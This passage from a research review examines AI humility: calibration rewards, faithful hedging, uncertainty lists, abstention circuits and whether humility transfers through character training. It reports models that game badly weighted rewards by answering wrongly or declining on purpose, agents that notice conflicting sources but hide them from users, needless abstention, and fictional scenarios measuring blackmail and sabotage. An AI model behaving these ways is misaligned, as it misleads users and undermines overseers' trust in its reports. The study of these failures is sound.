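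On NQ-Open, every method scored below a model that always abstained. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original model did, but the researchers had tuned its probabilities only on TriviaQA. More than 40% of the answers it released were wrong, far too many for either threshold.

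## Can a model learn to say how sure it is?

A filter that withholds doubtful answers has to use one threshold for everybody. If the threshold is 75%, it withholds an answer with a 60% chance of being right, even from someone who could check it in a minute. A model that gives the answer and adds "60% confident" lets the user decide whether to rely on it. A quiz player who loses nothing by guessing can write the answer down, while someone for whom an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good should check it first.

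A model's stated confidence helps only if it is reliable. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) warns that a model that says it is 95% sure but is right half the time is more dangerous than one that is simply wrong, because users have no signal to seek a second opinion.

Just asking a model to state its confidence as a number helps somewhat. Manning and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated was typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with about half the error. Later researchers have tried to train models to state their confidence more accurately.

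### How to score a stated confidence

Suppose a model states confidence q in an answer, and count the outcome as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap (q − outcome)², so lower is better. If the answer is right with probability p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

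Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. The forecaster therefore does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between q and the outcome, its average would be p + (1 − 2p)q. This is lowest at q = 0 when p is 0.3, and at q = 1 when p is 0.7. Such a rule would teach a model to claim complete certainty one way or the other.

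The Brier score alone is still a bad training reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

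Their solution, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². On average the model gets

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

Stating the true probability therefore earns p², and any other number earns less. The table shows what happens when an answer has a 30% chance of being right.

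| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

Claiming 90% costs 0.36 points on average compared with stating 30%. Under ordinary 1-or-0 grading it would have cost nothing.

Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing its most likely answer. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize having come in 1911 and 0.3 to 1908, and states its true confidence, it earns 0.36 on average for answering 1911 and 0.09 for answering 1908. It earns nothing for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

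Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, connect rewards of this kind to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Imagine that the model states q before an examiner draws a confidence threshold t at random. If q is above t, the answer counts, and it earns 1 if right and −t/(1 − t) if wrong. Otherwise it counts as an abstention and earns 0. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often than high ones, with density 2(1 − t), a right answer earns on average

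∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²,

and a wrong one earns −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q². This is exactly the RLCR reward, so training with it prepares a model for many different error penalties at once. An abstention reward fixes a single one.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To vary how much relevant information the model had, they removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model reasons, gives its answer, analyses what could be wrong with it, and then states its confidence in the answer.

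The table compares RLCR with the original model and with training for accuracy alone. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | HotpotQA: right | Gap | Discrimination | Six other sets: right | Gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
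| Accuracy training | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy training + separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and didn't lower it on the other sets. MIT EECS reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%, which matches the drop from 37 to 3 points on the training task. On unfamiliar questions, the error roughly halved to 21 points, which is still large. A user who saw "80%" on such a question couldn't assume the answer had an 80% chance of being right.

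The article also says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. It did on the six unfamiliar datasets, where the gap grew from 40 to 46 points. On HotpotQA the gap shrank from 53 to 37, probably because accuracy rose by 23 points while the model's stated confidence stayed near 100%.

The RLCR reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the accuracy-trained model had to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on HotpotQA narrowed only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model without the analysis had a gap of 9 points and used less than half as much text.

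Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention, with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The resulting model had a gap of 31 points on HotpotQA. They argue that this reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. But they told the model never to abstain during the test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would have chosen which questions to decline.

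A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems for training. RLCR again nearly matched accuracy training (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the gap on maths from 26 to 10 points. A version that first imitated 500 written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but it got only 43.8% of non-maths questions right, against 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer while reasoning, then entered a seemingly random number as its final answer. Telling the model not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

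### Right on average, useless for one answer

A small gap doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, all the methods reached about 90% accuracy. The accuracy-trained model's confidence was 85–100% on every question, in this set and all the others, so it looked well calibrated here by coincidence.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half its questions and 25% of the time on the other half. It could state 60% every time, or state 95% on the first half and 25% on the second. Both have a calibration gap of zero, but the RLCR reward is higher for the second. Always stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.6², or 0.36, while stating the right figure for each question gives (0.95² + 0.25²)/2, or about 0.48. In general, the extra reward for stating the right figure for each question instead of the overall average is the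 variance of p, the model's chance of being right on a given question.

So the training favours informative numbers, but how informative they can be depends on what signs of error the model has. RLCR's discrimination, 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the six other sets, is well above chance but slightly below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues report for most published results on factual questions. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the six other sets also include maths and science.

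The model's confidence scores can also be inconsistent with each other. Damani and colleagues had the model answer the same question many times and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets. A user who asks for a date twice could get two different answers, each with 70% confidence.

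### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A reward that gives calibration too much weight relative to correctness can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the Brier score, a model that states its true probability p of being right earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k at 2, this is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then does better on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking".

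They compared reward functions on three small models. The table shows how often one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly answered questions much like those in Damani and colleagues' modified HotpotQA. The harder questions were missing passages needed to answer them.

| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
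| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The doubled Brier reward cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gives up when it is unlikely to be right. The logarithmic reward makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of being right is below about 65%, and accuracy fell further. Some replies were "Unknown" with confidence 0. A test that counted only abstentions and calibration would give this model a high score for humility, even though it was declining questions it might have answered correctly.

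A developer who tested only on the unmodified HotpotQA could easily miss the problem. The model had all the passages there, and the doubled Brier reward lowered its accuracy by less than a point. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero. Damani and colleagues had found that the logarithmic reward failed completely on an artificial guessing game but not on HotpotQA.

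In theory, a model maximizes the RLCR reward by answering as accurately as it can. But Qwen2.5-3B was about two points less accurate on DeepMath when trained with RLCR than when trained for correctness alone. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules has the same theoretical property, yet it reduced accuracy far more, from 53% to 33% on the easier DeepMath problems. One possible reason is that when p is small, the hybrid gives only about half as much reward as RLCR for an attempt with honestly reported confidence, so getting better at hard problems increases the reward less.

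Rewards can also penalise one kind of error more than the other. The RLCR reward penalises a model equally for stating its confidence 20 points too high or too low. Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalise either overstatement or understatement more heavily, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction with the lighter penalty. A developer of a medical assistant might penalise overstatement more, accepting some needless doubt in exchange for fewer false assurances.

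The comparison doesn't settle what a model should do when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or offer a guess with confidence near zero. Both replies can be honest, but they differ for the user, and whoever designs the reward has to choose which one to score as correct.

### What the number tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test topics, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73.

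The researchers then compared the predictions with the model's consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option. Consistency and accuracy usually go together, but a model that almost always picks the same wrong option is highly consistent and almost never right.

On arithmetic questions close to those used in training, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, matched its accuracy almost perfectly (0.99, against 0.84 for consistency). On medical topics absent from its training, they matched its consistency more closely (0.94, against 0.81 for accuracy). Across all the models, predictions resembled consistency more as questions got further from the training data. On questions with four options, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions because it kept choosing the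 same wrong option.

Yax and colleagues think two kinds of self-knowledge are involved. A model can detect how settled its answer is, and this works on any subject. It can also learn from its results which kinds of question it tends to get right, much as an outside observer could, but this doesn't carry over to other subjects. If so, training generally won't lower a model's confidence in a firmly held error unless it includes similar questions that the model got wrong.

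This would help explain why RLCR's gap was 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 elsewhere. But the two experiments differ, since Yax and colleagues' models didn't reason before predicting, and the versions trained to predict could no longer answer questions. If the explanation is right, developers need training questions that resemble the ones users ask.

### From numbers to words

Most people don't expect a percentage after every sentence, so an assistant also needs to choose between "it was", "it was probably" and "I think it was". Researchers call the wording *faithful* when it matches the model's uncertainty, which they usually estimate by asking the same question several times. If the model answers 1911 in six attempts out of ten, "It was definitely 1911" is unfaithful. If it answers 1908 all ten times, "It was 1908" is faithful even if the correct year is different.

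In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) split the task in two. They first train a model to write a confidence score after each sentence. The main reward depends on how closely these scores match the consistency of the model's sampled replies, and smaller rewards depend on accuracy, ordinary calibration and format.

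The new element is a second judgment. The model also predicts what share of its confidence scores will turn out to be faithful. If the prediction is F and the true share is G, its self-assessment score is

Z = 1 − (F − G)².

When a reply's reward for faithfulness is above its group's average, the training algorithm multiplies the difference by 1 + Z. Suppose the difference is 0.2. If the model predicted its faithfulness exactly, Z is 1 and the difference doubles to 0.4. If it predicted 50% and the true share was 100%, Z is 0.75 and the difference becomes 0.35. Replies below the average are not adjusted, so a model can't make up for unfaithful scores by predicting their faithfulness accurately.

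In the second stage, another language model rewrites the reply. It receives a confidence score for each sentence and a choice of hedges to match, along with details such as the intended audience. Separating the stages lets a developer change the style without retraining. It also helps prevent stock hedges, since models trained with reinforcement learning tend to repeat a few phrases and the usual measure of faithfulness doesn't penalise repetition.

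The table shows average results on ten sets of questions. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Right | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged examples | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (numbers) | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Metacognitive feedback (numbers) | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
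| Metacognitive feedback, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Training used only 2,000 questions about obscure facts, but the gains extended to maths and other subjects. Turning the numbers into words lost little. The second judgment made a large difference for Qwen3-8B and a modest one for Llama. The small models express uncertainty more accurately than GPT-5, which scored only 0.61 for faithfulness even with a prompt designed to improve it. But GPT-5 got 69% of the questions right, so a user who wants right answers would still be better off with it.

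Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the rewritten replies with replies from a model fine-tuned on hedged examples. People preferred the rewritten ones 98% of the time for both diversity and naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for how well the hedges suited the context. The older fine-tuning method often repeated the same hedges and sentence patterns, so it was easy to beat on style. The test shows that people prefer varied hedges to formulaic ones, but not whether they prefer a hedged answer to a confident one, or whether the wording helped them decide which answers to trust.

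### Answers with many claims

A biography or a summary of a disease may contain dozens of claims. If a reply makes 20 independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, it will contain two errors on average and has a 12% chance of being entirely right. A single confidence for the whole reply would be 12%, which is accurate but doesn't help the reader find the errors. Hedging every claim would make the reply tedious.

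Training examples can make the problem worse even when everything in them is true. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long, human-written answers full of specialised details, then checked each claim in biographies the model wrote. As they increased the share of these answers used in training from 10% to 100%, the proportion of true claims in the biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. The model had apparently learned to supply the kind of details it didn't know.

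Adding LIMA, a set of especially helpful sample replies, made the trade-off more pronounced. With 10% of the long answers, it raised the helpfulness score from 22.1 to 34.7 but lowered the proportion of true claims from 56.5% to 51.0%. GPT-4o, which judged helpfulness, was told to ignore truth, so its score is closer to a measure of how informative a reply looks.

Conversely, when Wu and colleagues edited the training answers to remove claims the model was unsure of, its replies became more truthful but less helpful. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports the same pattern for this method and points out two weaknesses. A model's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to what it knows, and writing an answer can require background knowledge that none of the answer's claims mention.

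Wu and colleagues' alternative, called UNIT, keeps the training answers whole. GPT-4o splits each answer into single claims, and the researchers measure how uncertain the model being trained is about each one. They then add a "reflection" section at the end of the answer, listing the most uncertain quarter of claims. After training on these examples, the model writes a full answer followed by a list of the claims it doubts. The answers themselves showed no significant loss of helpfulness or truthfulness across all the settings.

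The lists were much better at reflecting the model's uncertainty than at catching errors. To measure error detection, Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model listed and the share of true claims that it left off, so 50% is chance. Scores ranged from 50.5% to 54.7%. For example, a model could score 54% on a reply with 50 true and 50 false claims by listing 15 of the false claims (30%) and 11 of the true ones (22%). A reader who checked all 26 listed claims would find 15 errors and miss the other 35.

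Better training alone wouldn't fix this, because even with perfect knowledge of the model's measured uncertainty and the best possible cut-off, the score would have reached only about 62%. The fixed share of a quarter is also a weakness, because a model that is accurate on a subject will learn to mark some correct claims as uncertain, and a less accurate one will leave many errors unmarked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may also give users more to check.

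Giving each sentence a confidence score is a compromise between one score for the whole reply and a separate mark for every claim. Liu and colleagues do this, and Tan and colleagues describe a similar method, LoVeC, which rewards each sentence's confidence according to whether a judge finds the sentence true. But one sentence can contain both reliable and doubtful details. "Curie won her second Nobel Prize, for chemistry, in 1911" gives a field and a year, and a reader who sees a low score can't tell which one to check. A hedge next to the doubtful detail makes this clear, as in "Curie won her second Nobel Prize for chemistry, I think in 1911."

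## Is humility one trait, or a set of separate habits?

Training can teach a model to hedge a doubtful date. It is less clear whether that model will also decline questions it can't answer, keep a correct answer when a user objects, or mention that two of its sources disagree. If humility is a single trait, training one of these behaviours should also produce some of the others. Developers will need to train and test each one separately if humility is a set of habits. The evidence so far fits separate habits better, but it is indirect.

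To count as one trait, humility would have to meet two conditions. A model that is humbler than others on one task should also be humbler on other tasks, however the questions are worded, and training that changes one humble behaviour should change the others too. But timidity could also meet both conditions. A more timid model would abstain, hedge and give way to users more, whether or not it was right, while a humbler model would abstain or hedge only when it lacked knowledge and give way only when the user had a good reason.

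There are two views of what training does. On the character view, a model has learned from its training text what many kinds of people and fictional AIs are like, and which qualities tend to go together. Examples of a careful, candid assistant then lead it to act like that sort of character, even in situations the examples didn't cover. On the habit view, training strengthens particular responses in particular settings, so learning to say "I don't know" to trivia questions mostly changes how a model answers trivia questions.

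Studies of individual behaviours give mixed evidence on whether humility is one trait. Şenol and colleagues found that two models with similar calibration differed threefold in restraint, which counts against a single trait. Shi and colleagues trained a model to abstain on unanswerable maths problems, and it also declined factual questions that have no answer, though it may just have become more likely to decline questions in general.

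### Agents that notice a conflict and don't mention it

Sun and colleagues scored several humble behaviours in the same run of an agent, so their results show whether these behaviours go together. They tested five combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and returns their results. The combinations were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5, a small Nemotron model with its own harness, and Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5.

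Some questions came with two passages that gave contradictory answers, and the researchers paired each with a version in which the passages agreed. Other questions came from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three sets of tasks that require many rounds of searching. The researchers first asked each model these questions without tools, then asked whether it stood by its answers. They kept the questions where the model stood by a wrong answer, because a successful search would contradict that answer.

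A GPT-5 judge read everything the agent wrote before its final message and flagged cases where the agent named a specific conflict, an error in its own belief, or a missing fact. The recognition score combines the share of these flags that fell on conflict questions with the share of conflict questions that were flagged. Follow-up is how often, after recognising a conflict, the agent made a new tool call, didn't repeat an earlier one, and finished with an answer. Disclosure is how often, when the agent answered a conflict question wrongly, its final message told the user about a specific disagreement or alternative. The table gives some of the results for conflict questions, with recognition out of 100.

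| Agent | Question set | Accuracy | Recognition | Follow-up | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | BrowseComp | 55.2% | 90.0 | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | MoNaCo | 8.3% | 33.7 | 37.8% | 13.9% |
| Nemotron 8B | BrowseComp | 8.3% | 32.2 | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron 8B | MoNaCo | 30.2% | 37.8 | 8.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | GAIA | 51.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

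On BrowseComp, Claude Code recognised conflicts far better than Nemotron but mentioned none in its roughly 52 wrong final answers. Nemotron disclosed many more, so recognising a conflict and telling the user about it don't seem to come from one underlying trait.

Disclosure on its own looks more consistent. GPT-5 disclosed a conflict in at most about 3% of its wrong answers on all four sets of questions, while Nemotron did so in 23–68%. An agent can be fairly consistent in whether it discloses conflicts without being consistent in its other humble behaviours.

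Across agents and question sets, disclosure fell from about 38% where accuracy was lowest to under 10% where it was highest. Follow-up fell from about 45% to under 10%, and recognition showed no clear trend. Higher accuracy clearly didn't bring more humility, but it may not have reduced it either, because the disclosure rate covers only wrong answers. A capable agent may resolve most of the conflicts it notices and get those questions right, leaving mostly errors it never suspected.

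The researchers also recorded where in a run the conflicting answers appeared. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, agents most often mentioned the right one in the first tenth of the steps. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents notice conflicts early and then fail to follow up. This is plausible, but an agent can mention a candidate answer without noticing that it contradicts another.

### One instruction, different effects

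Sun and colleagues then added a short passage to each agent's instructions, telling it to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name any conflict, and state any remaining doubt in its final answer. The agent still had to give an answer. The table shows the results for three of the agents before and after the change.

| Agent | MoNaCo: disclosure | MoNaCo: accuracy | BrowseComp: disclosure | BrowseComp: accuracy |
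|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% | 0.0% → 3.9% | 55.2% → 56.0% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% | 3% → 30.8% | 29.4% → 23.5% |
| Nemotron 8B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 30.2% → 11.1% | 41.0% → 47.3% | 8.3% → 7.0% |

GPT-5's lack of disclosure was consistent across tasks but depended on how the prompt was worded. Adding a few sentences of instruction raised its disclosure on MoNaCo by 59 points. The same sentences raised Claude Code's disclosure by 47 points on MoNaCo but only 4 on BrowseComp. If disclosure came from a general disposition, it shouldn't depend this much on the task.

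More disclosure often came with lower accuracy, though the size of the drop varied. On BrowseComp, GPT-5 disclosed a conflict in 12 of 39 wrong answers, up from 1 of 36, and gave 3 fewer right answers out of 51, a drop that could easily be chance. The smaller Qwen model's disclosure on MoNaCo rose from 16.7% to 44.9%, and its accuracy fell by only one point. On GAIA, GPT-5 disclosed more and was slightly more accurate. Nemotron lost 19 points of accuracy on MoNaCo without disclosing any more than before.

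The study may make agents look less humble than they are. A plain "I don't know" or "please verify this" didn't count as disclosure. An agent may also have had no conflict to recognise because it never found the evidence that contradicted its belief. GPT-5's recognition score of zero on GAIA may partly reflect missing text, because the judge relies on the agent's written reasoning and OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's in full. On a deliberately difficult sample, the judge's labels matched the majority of three human annotators 70% of the time for recognition and 72% for disclosure. Sun and colleagues didn't try the same model in different harnesses, so they can't tell whether a model or its harness loses track of a conflict.

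### What models say about themselves

A questionnaire like Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's would be a much easier way to look for a trait. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, examined whether models' answers to questionnaires predict how the models behave.

Researchers gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two standard questionnaires. One measured the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness, and the other measured self-regulation. The models also did tasks that psychologists use with people to test risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Based on research on people, we can predict how questionnaire scores should relate to behavior on the tasks. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more.

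Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in people, and chance would give 50%. GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

The honesty task comes closest to humility. Models answered factual questions, half of which involved invented names, and rated their confidence. They then reviewed each answer and rated their confidence again. Han and colleagues measured calibration by comparing the first rating with accuracy, and consistency by comparing the two ratings. Self-reported self-regulation was related to calibration in the expected direction across the groups of models, but few of these relationships were statistically significant. In the Qwen family, all the self-reported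 traits were related to consistency in the expected direction. The study didn't include a humility questionnaire.

The researchers also told models to adopt an agreeable personality. This strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they dropped their view of a moral dilemma to match a user's. Training a model to describe itself as humble could similarly leave its behaviour unchanged.

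Later training seems to make models' self-descriptions more coherent, but not their conduct. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after this training. The trained models' questionnaire answers varied less from run to run, and their self-reported traits were related to one another much as they are in people.

The study is stronger evidence against using questionnaires to measure a model's traits than against models having traits. A model could behave consistently in ways that don't follow the human pattern. Much of the analysis compared repeated runs of the same model under different prompts and settings, whereas research on people compares individuals. Small fluctuations in one model's self-report might not predict its behavior even if large differences between models do. Han and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models.

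### What happens inside a model before it answers

If humility were one trait, its behaviours might share a mechanism inside the model. Researchers have made some progress in finding the mechanism for abstention.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains components that add their outputs to a running total, and the final total determines how likely each possible next word is. Because the outputs are added together, researchers can calculate how much each component pushes the model towards answering or abstaining.

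Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did this for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used answerable questions and three kinds of unanswerable one: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents when one is missing. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the scores it gave to possible first words:

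margin = highest score for a word that starts an answer − highest score for a word that starts an abstention.

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average discrimination of 0.81, so the models had some internal signal that an answer was missing. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

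To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each one. They tuned the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once while pushing every dial towards fully on and once while pushing every dial towards fully off. A component mattered to the decision if its dial stayed away from the setting it was pushed towards. In a typical model, only about 5% of components did. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering that had already built up.

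Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models abstained more on both kinds of question, with almost one needless abstention for every unsupported answer avoided.

Reading the components' contributions worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions, which lose information when the model adds them together. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins, and declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. For every model tested, it also did better than the margin on two sets of questions it wasn't trained on. Different kinds of unanswerable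 question therefore seem to leave similar traces, which suggests that recognising them is a fairly general ability.

This finding covers only part of abstention. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study questions that have an answer the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday. They cite earlier work which found that circuits for recognising names and other entities can cause hallucinations when they misfire. For example, a model might invent a paper title for a researcher whose name it recognises but whose papers it doesn't know. If separate mechanisms handle missing information and unfamiliar names, even abstention may not be a single habit. The study also doesn't show whether the same components affect hedging or giving way to a user.

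### Does trained character carry over?

The best evidence for the character view comes from training against misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. They then measured how often each copy would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal in fictional scenarios.

| Training material | Misconduct |
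|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that reason about ethics | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice was very different from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Good conduct alone wasn't enough. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and removing that step undid most of the benefit.

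Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about this constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to address blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers expected that if a model had a detailed picture of Claude's character, training it on some of that character's qualities would bring out the rest, which is the character view.

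Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that such background matters. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. By analogy, a model that learns to decline trivia questions might become more candid about its limits or only more reluctant to answer, depending on what it has learned about what kind of assistant it is.

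The same research also supports the habit view. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios like those in the test, the models' test scores improved but their results on separate audits didn't. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which some methods transferred widely and others hardly at all.

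*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports results between these extremes. AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on larger models. This shows that a trained habit can apply broadly. The results would support a general character only if training against deception also reduced sycophancy.

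None of this work measured humility itself. Kutasov and colleagues generated some training replies by instructing the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but they tested how this affected misconduct, not answers to factual questions. Humility may also be harder to transfer than good conduct. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong can apply the reason in a new setting, but one that has learned why it should admit doubt still needs to know which of its answers are doubtful, and it can't learn that from stories about candid AIs. Character training might therefore spread the willingness to disclose doubt while leaving discrimination unchanged. In calibration training, by contrast, much of the improvement in stated confidence failed to carry over to unfamiliar questions.

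### What a direct test would look like

A simple test would measure several humble behaviours in many existing models and see whether the same models do well on all of them. It would need a lot of models, because with only 14, the number Şenol and colleagues tested, a correlation between two measures must reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company aren't independent. The comparison should also control for accuracy, since more capable models might do better on every measure for reasons unrelated to humility.

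Training one behaviour and measuring the others would be more informative. For example, a developer could reward a model for abstaining on trivia questions it would get wrong. The table shows what each account predicts for behaviour before and after this training.

| Behaviour | Humility is one trait | Abstention is a separate habit | The model became timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines trivia it would get wrong | More | More | More |
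| Declines trivia it would get right | Little change | Little change | More |
| Declines legal questions it would get wrong | More | Little change | More |
| States higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones | More | Little change | Little change |
| Drops a right answer when the user objects without a reason | Less | Little change | More |
| Reports a conflict between its sources | More | Little change | More, even when they agree |

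Results in the first row can't distinguish between the accounts, although many studies of abstention training report little else. The developer should word the questions in several ways, because a few extra sentences changed the agents' disclosure so much. The developer should also train in the other direction, for example by rewarding disclosure of conflicts and then measuring abstention on trivia.

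The test needs two comparison models. The first would learn to abstain as often as the model rewarded for abstaining, but on randomly chosen questions, which would show the effects of timidity. The second would train on documents and stories about an AI that is candid about what it doesn't know, with no trivia questions. If the second model improved on every row while the model rewarded for abstaining improved only on trivia, humility would be a trait that developers can create, but not by rewarding abstention alone.

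## What should a humility target ask for?

Developers have to decide how much humility they want, whether they train it as a character or one habit at a time. If a model is 70% sure of an answer, it could give the answer, add a doubt or decline. The right choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the best-known written targets don't specify this.

### What developers have written down

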